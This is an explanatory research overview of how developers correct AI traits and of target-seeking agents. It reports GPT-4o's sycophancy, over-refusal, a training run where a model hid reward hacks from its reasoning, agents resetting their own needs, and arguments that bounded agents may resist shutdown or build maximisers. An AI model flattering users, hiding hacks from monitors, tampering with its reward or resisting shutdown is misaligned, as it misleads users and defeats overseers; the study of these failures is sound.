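Some errors become visible only after release, when many more people use the model, in more ways than its developer could test. The developer then reads the complaints, measures the released model and adjusts the training of the next one. This feedback loop can overshoot, as a learned multiplier can within a training run, but each cycle can take months.

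### How delay alone creates swings

Suppose a trait is 1 unit above its target and each new release removes 80% of the previous release's error. The error falls from 1 to 0.2, then to 0.04 and 0.008, and the trait never falls below its target.

Now suppose the developer has to plan each release before the complaints about the current one arrive. The correction then removes 80% of an error that is one release old:

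$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.8\,e_{t-1}.$$

If the first two releases both have an error of 1, the next five have errors of 0.2, −0.6, −0.76, −0.28 and 0.33. The third release, at 0.2, is close to the target. But the developer is still correcting for the second release's error of 1, so the error drops by another 0.8 and the fourth release overshoots to −0.6.

Smaller corrections avoid overshoot. With the delay, the error approaches zero without crossing it only if each correction removes at most 25% of the old error. At 25%, if the first two errors are 1, the next four are 0.75, 0.5, 0.31 and 0.19. Between 25% and 100%, the error swings above and below zero but shrinks over time. At 100%, it repeats the cycle 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, and above that the swings grow. Without the delay, the developer could remove the whole error at once and never overshoot.

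A developer can also keep making large corrections by subtracting those already made from the original error. In the example, the developer would know that the last release had removed 0.8 of the original error, and would correct for the remaining 0.2 instead of the full 1. This works only if the developer can predict how far a change in training moves the trait.

Old training data adds another delay. When example answers no longer match the developer's priorities, training on them moves the model toward a target that the developer has already abandoned. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) calls this "specification staleness" and proposes generating fresh answers with the current model instead.

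These results come from arithmetic alone, and nobody has fitted the calculation to a company's releases. Real developers adjust many traits at once and can withdraw a release that goes wrong.

### GPT-4o becomes too agreeable

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It responded to the problem on Sunday by changing the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

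The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Such changes can compound. Under a squared penalty, the steady offset is $s/(2k)$, so it doubles if the upward pull $s$ doubles or the penalty's weight $k$ halves. A developer who tests each change separately sees the offset double in each test, but releasing both together quadruples it.

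OpenAI's tests didn't catch the update's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger user trial might have given the same result. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a study in *Science* in which people preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave them bad advice. If a company adjusts its models to such ratings, it will settle on one that is too agreeable, and the ratings will still look good. This error is a steady offset caused by a biased measurement, without delay or oscillation.

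The rollback itself couldn't overshoot, because it restored a model whose behaviour OpenAI already knew. A retrained model has no such guarantee.

### GPT-5 seems too cold

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it was distant. On 8 August, the company said it would let paying Plus subscribers keep using GPT-4o, according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. A week later, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reported that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had promised a warmer model.

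OpenAI then made GPT-5 use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in flattery. Some users disliked this version too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

GPT-4o became too agreeable, GPT-5 was too cold, and OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer. These two reversals are weak evidence of an oscillation. If four versions of a model had unrelated, random levels of warmth, warmth would reverse direction twice in 10 of the 24 possible orders, or 42% of the time. In the delay example, one full swing takes about six releases, so a handful of updates could hardly show a repeating pattern.

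GPT-5 was also a new model, so its tone may have had little to do with the April episode. Users also complained about shorter answers, slower responses and tighter usage limits. On the first day, a fault in the system that chose between versions of GPT-5 made it seem "way dumber", according to the statement that Willison reproduced. Nobody has published a measurement of warmth or sycophancy that covers all these versions on one scale.

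Complaints can even change direction while the target stays the same, because users want different things. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. Suppose users' preferred levels of warmth follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and people complain when the model is more than 0.2 from their preference. At 0.5, 9% find the model too warm and 9% find it too cold. At 0.6, 25% find it too warm and 2% too cold. A company that reacts to whichever group is louder could keep adjusting a model that was already at the best single level.

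Altman also said that users would soon be able to adjust the model's style themselves. Each user could then choose their own target, so the company would no longer have to settle the disagreement by retraining.

### Warmth and accuracy share a dial

Fixing one complaint can cause another if two traits move together. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this for warmth and accuracy in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They had the model's replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models on these conversations, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and asked them questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

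The later *Nature* version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), reports that warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. When a user also stated a false belief, the gap between warm and original models was 11 points, and when a user expressed sadness it was 11.9. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any of the four tasks without such additions.)

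To check whether any retraining would make the models less accurate, the researchers trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Depending on the test condition, error rates rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13. Retraining alone therefore doesn't explain the loss of accuracy, although the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in more than warmth.

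Standard tests mostly did not detect the problem. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on broad knowledge and grade-school maths, and all five refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer relying on those tests would have seen a friendlier model with no obvious drawback.

This coupling between warmth and accuracy could produce swings even if there were no delay. Suppose one adjustment controls both traits, and its best setting is 0.6 for warmth but 0.4 for accuracy. After complaints about coldness, the developer chooses 0.6. After complaints about flattery and errors, the developer returns to 0.4, and the model seems cold again. The swings continue because the developer keeps changing the target, even though each correction reaches it.

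It's unclear how far this applies to GPT-5. OpenAI described its change as subtle, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models until the gains in warmth began to level off. They compared only the original and fully warm versions, so their results don't show what a small increase would do. OpenAI's finding on flattery doesn't settle this question either, because a model can make more factual errors without flattering anyone.

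### Training against sycophancy can make a model stubborn

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that training a model only to resist persuasion can replace sycophancy with stubbornness. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in four open models. If a model's first answer was right, the researchers suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure; if the first answer was wrong, they gave the model a reference note with relevant evidence.

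Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 abandoned 71% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 61% of its wrong ones when shown evidence, averaged over four datasets. The researchers then trained two versions on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, one only to resist pressure and the other to accept evidence as well. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Dataset | Resist only: right answers abandoned | Resist only: wrong answers corrected | Both: right answers abandoned | Both: wrong answers corrected |
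|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (numerical reasoning) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training a model to resist pressure often makes it less likely to accept corrections, but not always. On fact checking, this training lowered the rate of corrections by more percentage points than it raised the rate of right answers kept. On obscure facts, it improved both. Across all four models, it reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, and Ma and colleagues count a loss of updating in 9 of those 12. Their count includes small losses, such as a drop of 1.2 points in one of two ways of presenting the evidence.

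The other four cases involved Qwen3-8B, which yielded only 17% of the time before training. Resistance training made it yield more on every dataset, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. The correction moved the trait in the wrong direction from the start, so these cases are not overshoot.

Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence worked on three of the four datasets for Llama 3.1 but on only one for Qwen3. Ma and colleagues found that yielding to pressure and accepting evidence involved many of the same components inside the models, and that the directions that steered the two behaviours were partly aligned. A change that weakens one behaviour therefore tends to weaken the other, which may explain the mixed results. Removing the shared part of the directions before steering modestly improved results on some models.

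In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models accept correct suggestions from users. For 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly, a hesitant user suggested the correct answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users accepted 27% to 47% of these corrections, compared with 61% to 75% for models that were only prompted to think step by step.

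That gap probably overstates the harm from training, because step-by-step prompting often made models more likely to go along with users who were wrong. The comparison also has no plain, untrained model, so it can't show how much acceptance fell.

The researchers' own method searches for chains of reasoning that make the right answer more certain, then trains the model on them with reinforcement learning. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised accuracy when the user's question contained an error from 11.5% to 50.3%, while the disagreement training raised it to 21.6%. The model trained with the new method also accepted 80% of correct suggestions, compared with 47% after disagreement training, and simply making a model agree more or less often couldn't produce both gains.

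Overcorrection can also make a model stop committing to an answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested instructions against sycophancy on Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao. In some settings, the instructions reduced switches from a correct answer to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points. But they sometimes led models to express uncertainty instead of giving the correct answer, especially DeepSeek and Doubao with their reasoning mode switched off. A developer who counted only wrong answers would miss this effect.

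### Refusals and a target that moved

Early chat models refused too much, including harmless requests such as how to "kill" a Linux process. OpenAI later changed its method, and by its own account the reasons were more complicated than correcting that overshoot.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the one phrased like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. It was both too permissive and too strict about the same information, so no change to its overall refusal rate would fix both errors.

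OpenAI's replacement, which it used for GPT-5, scores the response instead of the decision to refuse. One model rates its safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h\,s.$$

A refusal can still score well on helpfulness if it explains itself and offers safe alternatives.

Although training maximises this reward, the best level of detail can lie in the middle. Suppose helpfulness equals the amount of detail $d$, and safety on a risky question is $1-d$. The reward is their product, $d(1-d)$, which peaks at $d = 0.5$. On a harmless question, safety stays at 1, so the best level of detail is 1. If both scores are accurate, the target adjusts to each question without anyone setting it.

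To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It was also more helpful, but they measured helpfulness only on responses that a grader had judged safe, so the two models' averages cover different responses. Both models had safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how many harmless requests refusal training causes a model to decline.

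The target had also changed. Yuan and colleagues describe the earlier policy of refusing anything that closely resembled advice for wrongdoing as appropriate for GPT-4 in 2023. They argue that newer reasoning models can handle finer distinctions, so the new policy depends on whether a response would make harm materially easier. It allows a general overview of how car thieves work, for example. By their account, refusals fell partly because OpenAI changed the target, and that part of the fall isn't evidence that the earlier models had overshot their own target.

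### Grok's instructions in July 2025

A company can also change a released model in hours by rewriting its instructions. This shortens the delay but makes the size of the correction hard to predict. In early July 2025, after Elon Musk complained that the chatbot Grok was repeating mainstream media, his company xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise for Hitler. xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction.

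If that instruction caused the posts, xAI severely overshot its goal of a less cautious model and got an extremist one. However, in its public apology on 12 July, xAI instead blamed an update to the code around the model, which was active for 16 hours and made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. In that case, Grok's stance would have varied with the posts it was answering. The episode shows how quickly a deployed model's behaviour can change, but it's poor evidence about training toward a political target.

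### When the measurement improves and the behaviour gets worse

A correction can also appear to work because it changes only what the developer measures. Google found an example in an existing small training run that wasn't part of any production model. The run penalized reward hacking in the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning reward through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly.

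Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the drop in wording was. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, and the total grew by 26%, as the associated features did. There would then be 126 hacks at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

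Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. This comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, since models can learn more shortcuts during training anyway. Either way, the penalty made the written reasoning a worse measure of what the model was doing.

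## Agents whose own goal is a target level

In the methods described so far, the developer chose a level for some trait of the model, and training moved the model toward it. A target level can also be the agent's own goal, such as keeping 500 units of a product in a warehouse. The agent then acts on the world to reach that number, and the main concern is how drastic those actions might be. Some researchers think such an agent would be safer than one that maximises, because it gains nothing by going past the target.

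### Reward for getting closer

Animals keep their temperature, blood sugar and other internal levels close to fixed values, which biologists call homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a reward for a learning agent. Let $h_i$ be the current level of need $i$ and $h_i^*$ its setpoint. The "drive" measures how far the whole internal state $H$ is from its setpoints:

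$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}.$$

With $n = m = 2$, this is ordinary distance. The reward for a step is the drop in the drive, $D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$.

A hungry agent gets a positive reward for a meal. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that the same meal brings a negative reward if the agent is already at or past its setpoint. An agent with a fixed reward per meal would keep eating.

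The total reward also has a cap. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the rewards add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T.$$

The drives in between cancel out in the sum. Since a drive can't be negative, the agent can never earn more than its starting drive, $D_0$. An agent that starts with a drive of 3 can earn at most 3. If it makes itself hungry again to enjoy another meal, it loses 3 and then earns the same 3 back.

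However, the sum also ignores what happens between the start and the end. An agent that starves for most of the episode and eats just before the end gets the same total reward as one that eats immediately. Keramati and Gutkin show that discounting later rewards solves this problem. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the policy that earns the most reward also has the smallest discounted sum of drives.

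Splitting the reward into two parts shows why:

$$D_t - D_{t+1} = (D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}) - (1-\gamma)\,D_{t+1}.$$

The first part is potential-based shaping, with the negative of the drive as the potential, so it can't change which policy is best. The second part is a small penalty at each step for being off target. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 1% of the drive, and without discounting it disappears. This penalty makes the agent stay at the setpoint, and it means discounting can never raise the total above $D_0$.

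An agent with a capped reward can still keep acting and prepare for future needs. In the original model, the internal state stays the same unless the agent acts, so an agent could reach its setpoint once and then do nothing. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) let the internal state drift, as a body's does when it uses up food, so their agent has to keep acting. Agents can also learn to act early. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a cue came before a drug that lowered body temperature, and the agent learned to start warming itself at the cue. A warehouse agent with this kind of reward might likewise buy up supplies long before a shortage.

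### Targets for a running total

An agent that regulates temperature can read the current level from a sensor, but an agent whose goal is to collect exactly 14 apples needs a count of how many it has collected so far. A maximiser doesn't need this count, because one more apple has the same value to it whether it has 3 or 300. An agent with a target should pick the next apple if it has 13 and leave it if it has 14, even if the two situations are otherwise identical.

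In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add this count to what the agent observes and call it the stock. Without discounting, the stock is a starting value plus all the rewards so far, so a developer who wants 14 apples can start it at −14 and reward the agent for finishing near zero. For many goals of this kind, the agent can choose the best action from the current situation and the stock, without remembering its whole history. The researchers trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and used the stock to set its target final score. The agent could reach various scores within a range.

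### The case for bounded goals

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) starts from the biological fact that too much of a regulated quantity is harmful in itself. Eating without limit defeats the purpose of eating, as well as using up resources that other goals need. An agent whose goal is to keep a quantity at a target level needs no separate rule against excess, whereas a paperclip maximiser can always gain from one more factory.

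The argument gets stronger when an agent has several targets. Suppose one level is 10 units off target, another is 1 unit off, and the penalties are squared. Moving the first level one unit closer reduces the total penalty by 19, while correcting the second reduces it by only 1. The agent therefore works on whichever level is furthest from its target. If its goals were unbounded and the agent added them up, its best plan would often be to put all its effort into the one that was easiest to increase.

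An agent with all its levels on target would also lose little if it were switched off, as long as the levels don't drift. If they do, the agent has to keep running to correct them, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off.

### Making sure without limit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a gap in this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, illustrates the gap with an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still become more certain that there are ten, and by its own standard this is always better than stopping.

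Suppose the agent scores 1 if the number of paperclips is right and 0 if it isn't, and it is 99.9% sure the number is right. A recount that makes it 99.99% sure raises its expected score by only 0.0009, but the goal has no penalty for the recount, or for the extra computers and guards that would make the count still more reliable. The goal therefore limits the number of paperclips but not the resources used on them. Accepting any number from 8 to 12 would make it easier for the agent to be sure, but some doubt would remain.

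One repair is to subtract a penalty for effort from the agent's score. Suppose the agent starts with a 10% doubt, and each check halves the doubt but lowers its score by 0.001. The sixth check adds about 0.0016 to its expected score before the penalty and the seventh adds only 0.0008, so the agent stops after six. Another repair is to set a deadline. If only the number of paperclips at midnight counts, nothing the agent does after midnight can improve its score.

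The penalty for effort works only if the agent can't avoid it. The agent might build a helper that pursues the same goal but has no penalty for its own effort. Building the helper would take some effort once, and the agent could then stop working while the helper kept checking forever.

### Might a satisficer build a maximiser?

Armstrong (2011) had already made a more general version of this objection in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. The essay considers a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If utility is the number of paperclips and the threshold is 9, the agent accepts a plan with a 90% chance of making ten paperclips.

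Unless others punish agents for being maximisers, a maximiser with the same utility function does at least as well on average as the satisficer, because it always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Turning itself into a maximiser is therefore an acceptable plan for a satisficer whenever the threshold is within reach. If the satisficer can rewrite its own code, this may also be easier than working out what to do. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers can rule out every variant of this plan.

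A commenter on the essay gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by becoming a maximiser. On a game show, an agent tosses a coin. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it can take 9 or turn them down for 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 would take the 9, so before the toss it expects 8.5, which is below its threshold. A maximiser would take the 10, so it expects 9, which meets the threshold. A satisficer that commits to a whole strategy in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but in this game it would still act like a maximiser.

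The example doesn't show that satisficers usually prefer to switch. Once a plan meets the threshold, the agent has no reason to prefer a better one. This indifference is also a problem, because a harmless plan and a dangerous one can both meet the threshold, and nothing in the goal favours the harmless one. Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold doesn't help. Armstrong points out in the comments that the agent could do this by blinding itself or switching itself off, since it would then receive no evidence that could lower its expected utility.

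A goal that counts both overshooting and undershooting the target as failures avoids part of the problem. If 20 paperclips are as bad as none, building a paperclip maximiser would defeat the agent's purpose. But the agent could still build something that maximises the chance of hitting the exact number, and Bostrom's objection would apply to that.

### Aspiration-based agents

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tries to avoid utility functions altogether. Its agents have a target for the expected total of some quantity, which the project calls an aspiration. In principle, an agent that knows how to get the highest and the lowest possible expected totals can easily reach the target by tossing a weighted coin to choose between those two plans. But if the target were a pre-industrial global temperature, this agent might choose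 at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

The project's algorithm chooses more moderate actions at each step:

1. For each possible action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach.
2. It gives each action its own target. This is the current target if that lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
3. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it, then randomises between them so that the average is exactly right.
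4. After it sees what happened, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the new range.

The project illustrates this with an agent that shops for apples. The agent can walk to the market, which always gets it there in time, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with a probability of two thirds. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The expected number of apples therefore has a range of 3 to 6 if the agent walks and 2 to 4 if it takes public transport.

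Suppose the target is 3. If the agent walks, the target is at the bottom of the range, so it buys three apples. If it takes public transport, the target is in the middle of the range. On arrival, the new target is therefore 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6, so the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to buy three or six. It ends up with 0, 3 or 6 apples, each with a probability of one third. Both plans have an expected total of 3, but only walking reliably produces three apples.

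The project proves that the expected total equals the target if the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is achievable at the start. Usually only one or a few policies maximise a quantity, but many more give it a chosen average. The designers want to pick the safer ones from among these. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend the method to several quantities at once in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. For example, a user could ask for ten apples or oranges in any mix, at no more than one euro each. The agent has to remember its current target and update it after each step, much as Ávila Pires and colleagues' agent keeps track of its stock.

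Choosing the safer policies has been hard. In another of the project's examples, an agent had a week to collect 14 apples and could harvest at most six a day. One simple rule against extremes made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. Another made it do nothing for four days, so it had to harvest the maximum on the last two. Neither rule accounted for more than one step ahead. The project is working on measures that do, and it keeps some randomness in the choice of action, as quantilizers do.

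This design partly answers Bostrom's objection. A 90% chance of ten paperclips has an expected value of 9, so an agent with an expected target of 9 is already on target and gains nothing from another recount. But because the agent tolerates uncertainty, it can also accept the gamble between an ice age and a greenhouse. A developer can rule out that gamble by asking for the right number in every outcome, but then the agent again gains from being more certain.

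The design does not yet answer Armstrong's objection. The project's write-up acknowledges that an agent might cause other agents to maximise something, but treats this problem as out of scope. The design also assumes that people write the decision rule by hand, so that they can prove things about it. This excludes systems such as today's language models, in which a single trained network makes the decisions.

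### When an agent can reset its own needs

These arguments are about what an ideal agent would do. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested what a standard learning algorithm does with a capped reward when it can tamper with the levels the reward depends on.

In the main task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned almost 1 point if the agent was quick and 0.1 if it took all 640 steps. The agent also had three needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. The agent earned a reward whenever the drive fell.

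In half of the runs, the agent had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. PPO solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, it succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the action and in 0 of 20 with it.

Agents could earn more reward by reaching the goal than by giving up. Rises in need cancel out the rewards for falls, so an agent that never reaches the goal can't earn more than 0.75, however often it presses reset. An agent that presses reset once at the start earns that 0.75 immediately. If it then reaches the goal in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solution, it earns about 0.98 more, minus a little because its needs grow back along the way. Metoyer calculated discounted returns for 200 layouts of each task. The best plan that combined one or two resets with a solution earned at least 1.46 on every layout, while the trained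 agents earned about 0.7 on the main task.

The best policy would therefore have used the reset and also solved the task, but the agents failed to learn it. Their policy entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven actions, so they were choosing almost at random. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about 15% of episodes. They didn't press reset compulsively, and in two of the four settings they pressed it less often than a random policy would.

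Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random policy presses reset about once every seven steps, which may be enough to keep the needs low and collect most of the 0.75. The agent would then have little left to learn from the needs, and the reward for reaching the goal is too rare for it to learn much from that either. The reset also removes guidance toward the goal. Without the reset, picking up the key and opening the door reduce the agent's needs, but after a reset the needs are already so low that these steps can barely reduce them.

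A comparison with agents that had no needs fits this account. The default setting rescales advantages (how much better each action turned out than expected) within each small batch. With this setting, PPO solved the main task in 11 of 20 runs when it had only the task reward, in all 20 when it also had slowly growing needs, and in only 1 of 20 when it could reset those needs.

Metoyer then charged the agent for each reset.

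| Cost per reset | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent on resets | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

The sharp change between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 makes sense. When resets carried no penalty, the typical agent pressed the button about 39 times per episode. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, that many presses would subtract 0.39, less than the 0.75 the agent can get from its needs. With a penalty of 0.1, they would subtract 3.9. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would not be enough, so the result was not obvious in advance.

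The agents also wasted time without the reset. When needs grew quickly, many repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, because each pick-up relieved one need. The other two needs rose almost to their maximum, and at the fastest growth rate these agents received a reward of between −1.5 and −1.3 per episode from their needs. A cap on the total reward removes the incentive for this behaviour, but an agent can still learn it.

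Metoyer tested one learning algorithm in two small grid worlds, without varying the algorithm's bonus for policy entropy. That bonus could matter a lot when the failed policies are nearly random.

### Language models with two targets

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models could hold a level near a target when they only had instructions to do so. At each step, the model chose how much to consume. Consumption raised the level, which also went up and down at random. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of distance from the target. It also earned one point for each unit it consumed. The model saw these scores and the full history of the run.

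The researchers ran ten 100-step trials with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both models mostly held a single level close to its target. They then had to control two independent levels, each with a target of 100, which only meant doing the same easy task twice. In some trials, a model did this well for dozens of steps, then drove one level far past its target while keeping the other under control.

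In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption of one resource by five units at a time. By the end, that resource's level was 10,978 units above its target, while the other resource's level was 3 above. On the second-to-last step, the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for being off target. Stopping would have scored far better, so the model wasn't exploiting a flaw in the reward. It could only add to a level, so it had to correct an excess by consuming nothing and waiting. Both models could do this when they had one level to control.

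These results are evidence that a bounded goal in the instructions doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour, but they don't establish how often such a goal fails to limit behaviour. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the patterns partly by reading the logs, and they published selected examples instead of overall rates. Both models date from 2024, and the February 2026 revision of the paper covers no others, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

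The researchers suggest that the models may fall back on maximising when they are unsure, or may continue the pattern of their own recent actions instead of responding to the current level. The second explanation would fit the run in which consumption kept rising by five, and it would be easy to test. The model needs only the current levels to choose a good action, so a developer could hide the history and see whether the runaway behaviour stops.
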